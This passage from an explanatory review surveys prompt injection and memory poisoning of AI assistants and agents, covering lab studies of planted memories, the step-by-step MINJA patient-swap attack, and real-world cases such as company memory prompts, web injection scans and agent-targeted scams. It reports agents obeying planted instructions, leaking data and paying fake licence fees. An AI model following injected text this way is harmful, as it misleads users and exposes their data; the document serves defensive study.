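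For Claude, the live test included 19 behaviour goals, of which 18 succeeded. Multiplying by the earlier injection rate gives a rough estimate for untested attacks of this kind:

64.2% × 18/19 ≈ 61%

For action goals, all six attacks worked again, so the estimate stays at 6.5%. Both estimates leave out attacks that fail in the laboratory but would work on the live product, and six cases is a very small sample. The live test does show that the attack works outside the laboratory.

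### Saving an instruction without obeying it

A model that refuses to save a planted note protects the user only if the model decides what to save, and many systems save material automatically. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested assistants that process incoming emails and calendar invitations without waiting for a request. An outsider could send a message saying, for example, that a colleague's email address had changed, and the assistant would save it.

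They ran 16 attack scenarios on five memory systems, each with four language models. On average, the systems stored the planted content about 98% of the time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL ever fell below 100%, and both transform incoming material before saving it. ExpeL stores records of how it completed past tasks, not facts.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with five open memory systems and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They added one planted instruction to one tool result, let the agent finish its task and then looked in its memory. These are the results for 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks:

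| Memory system | Instruction reached memory | Agent obeyed it in the same session |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 25.27% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 23.12% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 24.19% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 23.12% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 20.97% |

In four of the systems, the agent usually ignored the instruction, but the memory system stored it anyway. The record sent to the memory system includes tool results, so an instruction in them can reach memory even if the agent never acts on it. A prompt injection test that checks only the agent's actions would count most of these runs as successful defences.

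The insertion rates are high partly because Yang and colleagues counted a fragment of the instruction as well as a full copy or paraphrase, though a fragment may have no effect later. Pulipaka and colleagues required the intended meaning to survive.

Mem0 stored the instruction less often, probably because extracting facts drops some of the text. But attackers can adapt to that step. When Yang and colleagues had another model refine the instruction for each memory system, Mem0's rate rose to 77.42%. Existing memories did little to keep out new malicious instructions. With about 50 earlier conversations in memory, four systems still stored the instruction more than 95% of the time, and Mem0 stored it 47.58% of the time.

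### When several people share a memory

When people share an assistant's memory, one person's questions can change the answers another person gets. Fortune (2026) reports that everyone in a company can work with a single Claude "identity" in Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, and hand half-finished tasks to one another. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Tag as one agent that serves a whole channel and accumulates lasting context from it. A colleague, or someone who has taken over a colleague's account, could therefore influence what the agent later tells the others.

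AgentPoison, an early attack on agent memory published by Chen and colleagues in 2024, assumed that the attacker had much more access and could put records directly into the agent's memory. Each record contains a trigger, and the attack works when a later query contains the same trigger. This resembles a backdoor, except that the association is stored in the memory instead of the weights. The attack shows what a poisoned memory can do, but someone who can edit the database may have simpler ways to cause harm.

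*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which the attacker has only an ordinary user's access. It targets agents that store past questions with the reasoning that answered them, then use similar records as examples for new questions. The attack works only if the agent shares its memory between users.

Suppose the attacker wants a hospital's agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attack has three steps:

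1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B. The agent follows the explanation, and the system stores the question with the redirected reasoning.
2. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The agent now retrieves its own earlier records as examples, so it keeps redirecting.
3. Eventually the memory contains ordinary-looking questions about patient A paired with reasoning about patient B. When a doctor asks about patient A, the agent retrieves those records and may copy the mistake.

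Dong and colleagues report an average injection rate of 98.2% and an average attack success rate of 76.8% across medical, shopping and general-knowledge agents. Attack success ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients to 98.9% for steering shoppers to a different product with GPT-4o. An earlier version of the paper gave the better-known figures of over 95% for injection and over 70% for attack success on most datasets.

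### What happens when the memory already has good records

The agents in Dong and colleagues' experiments started with four records or none, although the attacker's queries were mixed with those of ordinary users. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack targeting a patient with six genuine records already in memory, two of them about that patient. They tried 50 versions of the false explanation on two small models.

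| Existing records | Attack queries | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: injection / attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: injection / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 100% / 62% | 100% / 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 27% / 7% | 99.95% / 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 50% / 20% | 94% / 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 100% / 38% | 98% / 27% |

Six genuine records were enough to stop most of the attacks when the agent retrieved only three at a time. GPT-4o-mini usually retrieved the genuine records and stopped producing the redirected reasoning, so fewer injections succeeded. Llama still accepted almost every poisoned query but used the correct patient's data to answer normal questions.

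Existing records reduced injection in MINJA's tests but hardly did so in Yang and colleagues' tests, because the studies define injection differently. MINJA defines it as the agent producing the attacker's reasoning, which good examples in memory can prevent. Yang and colleagues checked whether the planted text was in memory, and a system that stores whole sessions will usually save that text regardless of what else it has stored.

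Sunil and colleagues may be too optimistic in arguing that a real hospital system, with perhaps millions of records, would be much harder to attack. The total number of records matters less than how many resemble the question, and a new patient may have few. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of unrelated queries from other users. Raising it from 25 to 100 cut the success rate of the patient attack from 68.9% to 31.1%, probably because questions about different patients look alike. The shopping attack's success rate barely changed, falling from 98.9% to 97.8%.

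The hospital experiment was also small, covering one pair of patients and giving the attacker two or four queries, compared with 15 in Dong and colleagues' version. It shows that MINJA's reported success rates depend on a nearly empty memory in at least one application, but can't show how often the attack would succeed in a working hospital.

More recent attacks are harder to spot. *MemIncept*, a 2026 paper, describes queries that each look harmless but together steer the agent, so checking records one at a time could miss the attack. Selective memory doesn't fully prevent poisoning either. Wang and colleagues designed an attack to survive extraction and rewriting, and they report success rates of up to 95%.

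## How long and how strongly does a planted memory affect later behaviour?

The kettle company gains from a planted note only after three stages: the AI system saves the note, a later session fetches it, and that session uses it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured all three stages in 486 test cases on shopping, travel and finance. In each case, an agent received the attacker's text, the team ended the session and deleted the conversation, and the agent then received an ordinary request in a new session. On average across five models, the agents saved the planted content in 77.4% of cases. The saved content entered the new session's context in 86.3% of those cases, and achieved the attacker's goal in 64.6% of the cases where it did. The full attack succeeded 41.9% of the time, slightly less than the product of the three averages because the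 rates at each stage varied between models.

Attacks failed for different reasons at each stage. When the agent didn't save a planted note, it had usually refused openly (71.3% of cases). When it saved a note but didn't retrieve it later, it usually hadn't searched its memory at all (79.4%). When it retrieved a note but didn't change its decision, the most common reason was that it kept to the criteria it already had (52.7%).

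Models with similar overall rates can therefore have very different weaknesses. In the shopping tasks, GLM-5.1 saved only 37.0% of the attacks but acted on every one it later retrieved, for an overall rate of 34.6%. Llama 3.1 8B saved 96.3% and acted on 39.6% of those it retrieved, for an overall rate of 28.4%.

### Related and unrelated questions

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages with 400 planted memories, half meant to change what an assistant says and half what an agent does. They put each memory directly into the store, so that even a model that rarely saves such memories could be fully tested. Half the later requests were on a subject related to the planted memory and half were not. A separate model chose which memories to place in the context.

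That model chose the planted memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once the memory was in the context for a related task, it changed an agent's actions in 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of cases. In conversations, the range was 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). For unrelated requests, no model used the memory more than 17% of the time.

The team suggests that a planted memory works best when it looks like useful background. An assistant is supposed to consider a customer's favourite brand when it recommends a kettle, but it has no reason to bring up kettles while helping with a tax form.

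The search method can weaken this protection. The team also tried an embedding search over 40 to 60 memories. When the search returned the top five, it included planted memories about behaviour for only 3% to 6% of unrelated requests, but this rose to 34% to 44% when it returned the top 15. Planted memories about actions came back for at least 98% of unrelated requests even when the search returned only five memories, probably because instructions to an agent resemble one another. Some systems skip the search and load every memory. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, content stored where the agent always loads it came back every time, compared with about half the time for content the agent had to search for.

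Notes that are hard to plant can still be easy to activate. Instructions to send out private data were among the hardest for Pulipaka and colleagues to get into memory. Once there, agents followed them more often than any other type, from 44.4% of tests for Sonnet to 66.7% for Gemini, including tests with unrelated tasks. The models seem more cautious about saving such an instruction than about following one already in memory.

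### Multiplying the stages

The three rates can be multiplied to estimate how often a planted instruction leads to an action on a related task. If a separate memory manager writes the notes, the estimates for the most and least resistant models are:

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.03, or 3%

DeepSeek V4 Pro: 0.825 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

Pulipaka and colleagues also followed the same examples through all three stages and published the end-to-end rates. The table compares these rates with the products.

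| Model | Saved by manager | Fetched | Used | Product | Published end-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% | Not reported |

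The published rates are mostly higher because they appear to start from notes that the models wrote with their own memory tools. For GPT-5.5, the end-to-end calculation starts with 79% of notes saved, which is much closer to the model's 91.5% with a memory tool than to its 46.5% with a manager. The published rates are labelled as results for an external memory manager, but the label refers to how the system selected memories, not how it saved them.

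The match for Sonnet is a coincidence. In the end-to-end test, it saved three notes out of 100, then fetched and used all three, which is too few to show that it always acts on such notes. In its results for conversations, multiplying the manager's rates (0.136 × 0.91 × 0.69) gives about 9%, but the published figure is 52%. For DeepSeek, 63% remains an estimate because the published results do not include that model.

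Sonnet's low rate for actions comes almost entirely from the first stage, so it would lose most of that protection in a system that saves notes automatically.

### False facts, preferences and instructions

The kettle company could plant a false fact, such as a win in an endurance test, or a false preference for its brand. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, false facts achieved the attacker's aim 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for changes to actions and 6.8% for changes to preferences. They argue that an agent can accept a fact as background, whereas a planted preference has to override the criteria the agent is already using.

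Planted brand preferences were much more effective in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, where they influenced 41.5% of conversations on average, even though half the conversations were on unrelated subjects. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Xie and colleagues' agents had to choose between options under constraints. Pulipaka and colleagues used a model to rate conversations from 1 to 4 and counted any score above 1 as influence, so an unprompted mention of the brand could be enough. A planted preference might lead an agent to mention a kettle often, but not to choose it in a strict comparison on price and capacity.

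How the attacker writes the note also matters. Torres and colleagues wrote each planted message with a later request in mind. For example, one message was about a colleague's changed email address, and the user later asked the agent to email that colleague. The agents' memories already held a simulated week of work. The planted content changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time, averaged over five memory systems and four models.

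The team then planted an ordinary prompt injection from AgentDojo. The memory systems stored it about as often, but it influenced later sessions at most 16.7% of the time. It was written to work as soon as the agent read it, so later requests seldom retrieved it. The 60% figure comes from conditions that favoured the attacker, who had guessed the user's request correctly in every scenario.

ExpeL had the lowest rates for planted content, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. The agent treats ExpeL's records of past tasks as examples rather than as established facts. But a system that resists delayed attacks fairly well can still be very vulnerable to immediate ones, as ExpeL followed the ordinary injection 92% of the time in the session where it first read the injection.

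### One poisoned result, many later tasks

Testing a planted memory with a single matching request can't measure how often it affects everyday use. Yang and colleagues therefore tracked the effect of their planted instruction across later sessions, using 155 task sequences of 3 to 60 sessions each. They usually planted it in the first session and never repeated it.

Behavioural reach is the share of sequences in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal at least once in a later session. Task-level behavioural reach is the share of all later tasks in which it does so. Neither measure counts the session in which the agent first read the instruction.

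The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences that each stayed within one kind of work, such as banking. In each pair, the first figure is for the original instruction and the second is for the version reworded to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks that fetched the instruction | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% / 93.4% | 21.0% / 44.0% | 45.7% / 71.0% |
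| Graphiti | 33.4% / 30.6% | 7.8% / 9.3% | 24.7% / 30.1% |
| Letta | 64.9% / 72.2% | 15.3% / 46.3% | 16.7% / 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% / 71.7% | 7.9% / 21.0% | 14.5% / 39.8% |
| Memora | 86.2% / 92.8% | 20.4% / 29.8% | 38.7% / 66.7% |

With the original wording, the agent obeyed the instruction in roughly a quarter of the tasks where it was retrieved, and in 14% with Mem0. Pulipaka and colleagues found far higher rates, 60% to 89%, but they used requests chosen to suit the planted memory, whereas here the agent was doing whatever task came next.

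Letta's two measures are almost equal, which means that when the instruction affected a sequence at all, it affected most of the later tasks in it. Letta always places a small core memory in the context, so an instruction that gets into that memory appears every time. With Memora, the instruction affected more sequences but fewer tasks in each.

The model also matters. When Letta ran with GLM-5.3-Flash, the reworded instruction returned in every later task but affected only 15.1% of them, compared with 46.3% for Luna. Graphiti had the lowest task-level reach with all four models tested, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on one model.

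### Why a stored instruction may never return

Graphiti nearly always stored the original instruction but fetched it for only a third of later tasks. It keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns only the short facts it extracts about how people and things are related. In one banking sequence that Yang and colleagues inspected, the full record contained the malicious instruction word for word, but none of the facts the search returned mentioned it.

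Memora's search also finds short facts, but Memora may then follow a link from a fact to the session it came from. In one example, it followed a harmless fact back to the poisoned session and added the instruction to the context, even though the instruction hadn't matched the search.

The effect also depended on the subject of the later task. In task sequences that mixed office work, travel, banking and Slack, the agent using A-MEM carried out the attacker's goal in 22.3% of later tasks in the area the attacker had targeted, but in only 3.5% of those in other areas. With Graphiti, the attack never affected a task outside the targeted area.

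### How one note becomes several

When an agent acts on a planted memory, it can create new memories. For example, the assistant might fetch the false preference and add the company's kettle to a wedding list. At the end of the session, the memory system may save a note that the assistant chose this brand for the customer. The note comes from the assistant's own work and may contain none of the attacker's original text.

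Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the original entry returns, and propagation when the poisoned content returns in an entry that the system created or rewrote later. They left fetched memories out of the session records they sent for storage, so propagation in their tests wasn't just the system copying them back into memory.

With the original wording, about 40% of the A-MEM tasks that fetched the poison received at least one of these later entries. The reworded instruction raised this share to 63% for A-MEM and from 23% to 54% for Letta. The later entries were usually fetched together with the original entry rather than alone.

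Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries may reinforce one another by making the instruction look like an established practice. That is plausible, but the extra entries could also be a result of obedience rather than its cause, since an instruction that agents obey more often will leave more traces in memory. Telling the two apart would require deleting the later entries in some of the sequences and comparing the results. In either case, deleting the original note may no longer be enough to stop agents from following the instruction.

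### How 5% and 45% can both be true

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before each of 31 mixed sequences. The share of later tasks affected fell from between 2.7% and 14.3% without these conversations to between 0% and 5.3% with them, depending on the memory system. With Memora, the attack affected 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of sequences had at least one affected task.

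The counts show how these figures fit together. The team ran each sequence with four different attacker goals, which makes 124 runs. The sequences contain 680 tasks, and 649 remain after removing the first task of each:

649 × 4 = 2,596 later tasks

5.32% of 2,596 ≈ 138 affected tasks

45.16% of 124 ≈ 56 affected runs

Affected runs therefore averaged about 2.5 affected tasks out of roughly 21, although the sequences varied a lot in length. If every later task had an independent 5.32% chance of being affected, about 59% of runs would have been affected. The actual share was lower because the affected tasks clustered in some runs.

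Results from Pulipaka and colleagues lead to the same pattern. For Kimi K2.6, the end-to-end rate for changing a conversation was 69% when the subject was related and 1% when it wasn't. If 2% of a customer's questions were about kitchen equipment, the attack would affect about 2.4% of all questions:

0.02 × 69% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 2.4%

An attacker who needs only one fraudulent payment would care about the 45%. The kettle company only needs the note to be recalled when the customer is choosing a kettle, so even the 45% is the wrong measure for it.

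### Does the effect fade?

In the mixed sequences without earlier conversations, the attack affected fewer tasks as more sessions passed, except with Letta. With Letta, it kept affecting about 15% of tasks, even more than 30 tasks after the agent had read the instruction. But Letta was also the one system where the attack had no later effect when 50 harmless conversations were already in memory. Yang and colleagues suspect that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory. An instruction may stay there for a long time if it arrives early, but may never get in if it arrives later.

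Timing mattered much less for some systems than for others. When the team planted the reworded instruction halfway through a sequence instead of at the start, Letta's task-level reach fell from 46.3% to 6.7%, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21.0% to 25.0%.

In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed zero, two or four unrelated work sessions between the attack and the later task. They tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent had saved the instruction, it followed it 70% of the time with GPT-5 if the task came immediately afterwards, and 60% after four sessions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 62.5% to 50%. With each model, nine attacks that had worked when there were no sessions in between failed after four, but three that had failed now worked.

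A planted note has less effect in a large memory, but it can still do harm. In another paper titled *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested two memory systems with 50, 200 and 500 earlier records. Even with 500, poisoned memories corrupted 38.6% to 44.4% of results. The agents' ordinary accuracy also fell as the memory grew, which suggests that the extra records crowded out useful memories too. However, the team excluded records that closely resembled the test case, which would have competed most strongly with the poisoned ones.

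A memory system can also make an instruction last longer than anyone intended. *MemSecBench* (2026) gives an example in which the system stores a temporary instruction without its time limit, so the instruction becomes a permanent rule.

All of these experiments measured time in simulated sessions or stored records, so they can't show how long a planted note would last over several months in a product, where the developer might change the memory system and the user might edit the notes.

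### Who decides whether an attack worked?

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a planted rule changes who receives a reimbursement. The agent still produces the expense summary the user asked for, but names the wrong company as the recipient. In an average of 55.7% of later sessions across four combinations of agent and model, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no odd behaviour.

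That average covers only cases where the agent had already saved the rule. The setup made saving likely, because the agent was told in the first task to adopt a working convention, and the team could ask once more if it saved nothing. GPT-5 also judged every result, including those of agents that ran on GPT-5. "No odd behaviour" means this judge found no loops, contradictions or similar faults in the log, but an accountant who knows the supplier might spot the wrong name at once.

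Language-model judges can be reliable when the question is narrow. Xie and colleagues used ordinary code when a particular tool call was enough to decide the result, and a language model for the rest. People who checked a random sample agreed with the model more than 98% of the time. Judging whether an instruction is still in memory is harder, because the system may have rewritten it. In two of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the attack succeeded six times even though the judge had found no planted rule in memory. Either the judge missed the rule or the attack reached the later session by some other path.

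The simulations leave out checks that might stop an attack in practice, and accurate judging can't make up for that. Pulipaka and colleagues counted an attempted action as a success, but a real bank or mail system might block it or ask the user to confirm. No simulated user noticed a strange recipient, corrected the assistant or deleted a note. Real users might not get much warning, though. In the 103 tests where GPT-5.4 didn't carry out the planted action, it openly refused in only 6 and silently ignored the instruction in 94. In those 94, a user would have seen nothing unusual, and the note would still have been in memory for the next request.

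## What has been observed outside the laboratory?

Reports of planted text in real use mix four kinds of evidence:

- In a demonstration, researchers attack a live product through their own accounts.
- An attempt is planted text that somebody finds in public, with no sign that any system obeyed it.
- A confirmed effect means that an outsider's text changed what a deployed system told or did for somebody else.
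- Confirmed harm means that a person or business lost something as a result.

Pulipaka and colleagues' attacks on ChatGPT and Claude were demonstrations, although 24 of 25 worked on each system. There are many demonstrations and thousands of attempts on record, but far fewer confirmed effects.

### Companies that asked to be remembered

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to add favourable entries about themselves to the memories of AI assistants. A web link can open most big assistants with a message already filled in, and a company can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog. When a reader clicks the button, the assistant receives a request to summarise the page and then to remember the company as a trusted source.

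The request arrives as the user's own message. An assistant that ignores every instruction in a web page might still follow this one, because nothing indicates that the user didn't write it. The wording is visible in the link's full address, but few people check it before clicking.

Over 60 days, Microsoft looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found just over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies were all real businesses, including health and finance sites and one security vendor. Some later reports wrongly gave the number of companies as 50. Most of the published examples were instructions to treat the company as an authority or a source to cite. The most aggressive were attempts to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy. The researchers traced the trend to free tools, including a ready-made code package, advertised as helping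 websites "build presence in AI memory".

The true number of companies is probably higher, since a button that nobody shared by email would not show up in email traffic. The report counts prompts but doesn't give the number of people who clicked. It does give customers a search query for finding such clicks in their own records.

Microsoft did not show that any recommendation changed. Its story of a finance chief who picks the wrong cloud supplier is hypothetical, and the one saved memory in the report comes from a staged example with a fictional website. The researchers say that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, no longer worked. The finding is strong evidence that people tried to plant notes in assistants' memories. Laboratory results make it likely that some of the notes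 were saved and later used, but nobody has measured how many.

### How much of the web contains injections?

The largest published count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. With a fourth colleague, they searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the team grouped the matches and reviewed them. Fewer than half were real: 12,075 of 27,860. These were on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion addresses:

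1.2 billion ÷ 9,676 ≈ 124,000

About one page in 124,000 contained an injection that the search could recognise. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

Site operators had written 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl on their own sites. Only 1.8% were in comments, forum posts and other contributions from users. Most of the people who wrote injections were therefore adding text to their own pages, as the kettle company would with its product page, rather than sneaking it onto somebody else's.

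But their aims mostly differed from the kettle company's. The most common template tells an AI system to output random numbers. Of the 15,387 injections, roughly 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, while about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to identify AI visitors. Many site owners seem to be using injection as a more forceful way to keep AI systems out.

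Khodayari and colleagues also tried the injections on 13 models, in 5,200 tests that asked the model to summarize the page. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied with the injections up to 8% of the time. When the models received a format that preserved the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows a sentence was in a hidden element or a comment, so the model has less evidence that the sentence is suspect.

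Four companies have published their own searches. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) also used Common Crawl, and selected suspicious pages by their wording before Gemini and then human reviewers checked them. The other three are *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks; Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint; and Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

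| Search | What it covered | What it counted | Evidence that anything worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses, plus two other search engines | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | Up to 8% compliance in the team's own tests |
| Google | Monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages | No totals; a 32% rise in the malicious category | None |
| Unit 42 | The company's own telemetry | 12 described cases; shares without totals | None confirmed for its main case |
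| Sewani | Live pages flagged by Forcepoint's telemetry | 10 pages | None |
| Zscaler | Malicious sites its researchers found | Two campaigns | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox |

The rows can't be added together because the lists overlap. Unit 42 and Sewani both list a page that tries to make an AI agent send $5,000 through PayPal, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a fake running-shoe shop.

All these searches are also more likely to find text that sounds like an injection. A search for telltale phrases would miss a buying guide that falsely calls one kettle the standard choice for hard water, because the guide contains none.

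### What the 32% rise means

Google repeated its scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category was 32% larger in February 2026 than in November 2025. News reports quote this figure more often than any other.

But without a starting number, nobody can tell how many pages the increase represents. A 32% rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It is also unclear from the post whether the increase is in counts or in shares of the archive, which matters because the monthly snapshots vary in size. Google lists businesses that try to make assistants promote them in a separate category, so the figure doesn't cover manipulation like the kettle company's.

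Even the injections classed as malicious seemed to be mostly experiments or pranks. Google found a few attempts to steal data, one of which was plainly a site owner's test. It also found some pages with commands to delete a reader's files, but thought these commands were unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, Common Crawl contains little social media, and the scan couldn't cover private email or shared documents.

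### Jokes that count as attacks

Security companies sometimes grade an injection by what would happen if it worked. Unit 42 says it does this because defenders can't see which payloads succeed. It therefore rates a line telling an AI system to delete its database as critical, however weak the attempt. The most common aim in Unit 42's data was irrelevant output, at 28.6%. An example is an instruction on one page to output the word "cabbage" five million times. Data destruction made up 14.2%, and attempts to get past automated content checks made up 9.5%.

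Sewani interprets ten pages as signs of active, weaponised attacks, but several look more like jokes or puzzles. One instructs the model to write a poem about corn, another to include the word "cows" in every summary, and a third not to reveal "the flag", which is what players look for in hacking competitions. A fourth is labelled "AI funnies" in its code. Sewani suggests the label is meant to mislead anyone who inspects the page, but the simpler explanation is that someone wrote the page as a joke.

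Sewani also takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. The larger scan by Khodayari and colleagues also found reused wording, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. But reuse doesn't necessarily indicate organised tooling, since people also copy jokes and "keep out" notices. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

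### Scams aimed at machines

Some attempts are plainly criminal. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve the page. The scammer used many hiding methods, including invisible text, encoded text and text that a script adds after the page loads, apparently hoping that at least one attempt would get through. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack fooling an ad checker in actual use.

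Zscaler reported in its July *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) that it had found a scam targeting coding agents. The scammer built documentation pages for a fake Python package and filled them with search terms so that agents looking for help with the package would find them. The scammer used hidden text and data meant for search engines to tell the agent that it needs a $3 licence key to fix an error, and to give it a payment link.

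The researchers gave 26 models a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, then sent them to the page. Four paid (two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), though no real money moved. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but it is a laboratory test of a real payload. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price on the page, so they don't show that an agent ever paid the scammer. The page also offers the same fake key to human readers.

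In the other campaign, a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contains text telling AI systems that it is the official site. None of the 26 models treated the fake as official when they also had the real site to compare. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

The security company Proofpoint has also found sellers on underground forums advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, which it describes as still experimental. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that some sell by subscription. The advertisements don't show that the tools work.

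People have also hidden "hire me" prompts in CVs. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports white text on a white background in a US court filing.

### An injection from a cloud provider

In the newest case, reported in The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer found in the first days of December 2026 that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning instructions meant for AI agents. After about an hour of normal use, some requests returned 7,153 bytes of English text instead of an answer. In it, the agent was asked for the computer's login name and public IP address, the address of the project's code, the agent's task and the instructions it was working under.

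The developer repeated the requests with a different program and checked the server's certificate. Both tests pointed to the company's own systems rather than a tampered tool, although another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed the behaviour and said that heavy automated use had triggered an anti-abuse countermeasure. It said it would stop returning countermeasures as prompts. This explanation doesn't fully account for why a single request could return the text.

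There is no evidence that any agent sent the information, and The Hacker News notes that the company hasn't said whether it received any. Still, the case shows a risk in trusting tool results from known suppliers. The answer came from the right supplier, with a valid certificate, but contained instructions that the user had never agreed to.

### Demonstrations on live products

Demonstrations show that more serious attacks have been possible. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, became public in June 2025. An attacker could send an email that caused Copilot to leak files from the recipient's OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams while doing routine work, even if the recipient never opened the email. Hive Security describes it as the first prompt injection shown to work on a production AI system without any click from the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

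Memory attacks on live products began earlier. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, which made the Mac app send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data, but outside content could still write to the memory. In early 2025, Rehberger used a document to plant false facts in Gemini's memory, such as that the user was 102 years old. The document contained instructions to save them only after the user replied with a word like "yes". Waiting for agreement in this way was later very successful in Dash and colleagues' benchmark.

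Unit 42 has demonstrated a similar attack on the long-term memory of a travel assistant that its researchers built on Amazon's Bedrock platform. A planted web page influenced the summary that the assistant saved at the end of a session, and the assistant then leaked details of later conversations. Because the researchers tested their own assistant, the result is evidence about the design rather than about a product with customers.

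Browsers that act for their users give attackers more ways to inject instructions. OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) summarises a March finding by the security company Zenity Labs that a malicious calendar invitation could make the Comet browser send out local files and passwords from the 1Password manager. Perplexity released patches, but some weaknesses remained in the default settings.

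*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July, one of them involving poisoned memory. The best-described attack comes from Manifold Security, which found that any other browser extension could fake a user's click and set off one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, including one that reads Gmail. This isn't really prompt injection, because the attacker needs an extension on the victim's computer instead of planted text. But the mistake is related, since the assistant acted on a request without checking whether it came from the user.

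### New pages that changed AI search answers

False claims are easier than hidden instructions to test on live products, because anyone can publish a page and ask about it. In December 2024, the *Guardian* built a fake product page for a camera and asked ChatGPT's search tool whether the camera was worth buying. With no hidden text, the answer was positive but balanced. When the page contained a hidden instruction to be favourable, the answer was entirely positive, even if the visible reviews were bad. Hidden fake reviews also influenced the answer without any instruction.

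That test gave ChatGPT the page's address. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, ran a stronger one. He spent about 20 minutes writing a false article on a personal website. It named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search repeated the claim to people who asked about the subject, while Claude didn't repeat it as fact.

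Nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating technology journalists, so the search had no competing pages to find. This fits Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which adding honest passages sharply reduced the success of planted ones. Claims planted about a new kettle with no independent reviews would face about as little competition as those about the invented championship. A popular model with hundreds of reviews would be a harder target, but neither test included one.

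### Did the Pravda network change chatbots' answers?

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages, is the best-known case in which outside content may have changed what AI systems do. The sites publish millions of articles a year but have few human readers, so researchers suspect that the articles are intended for AI systems.

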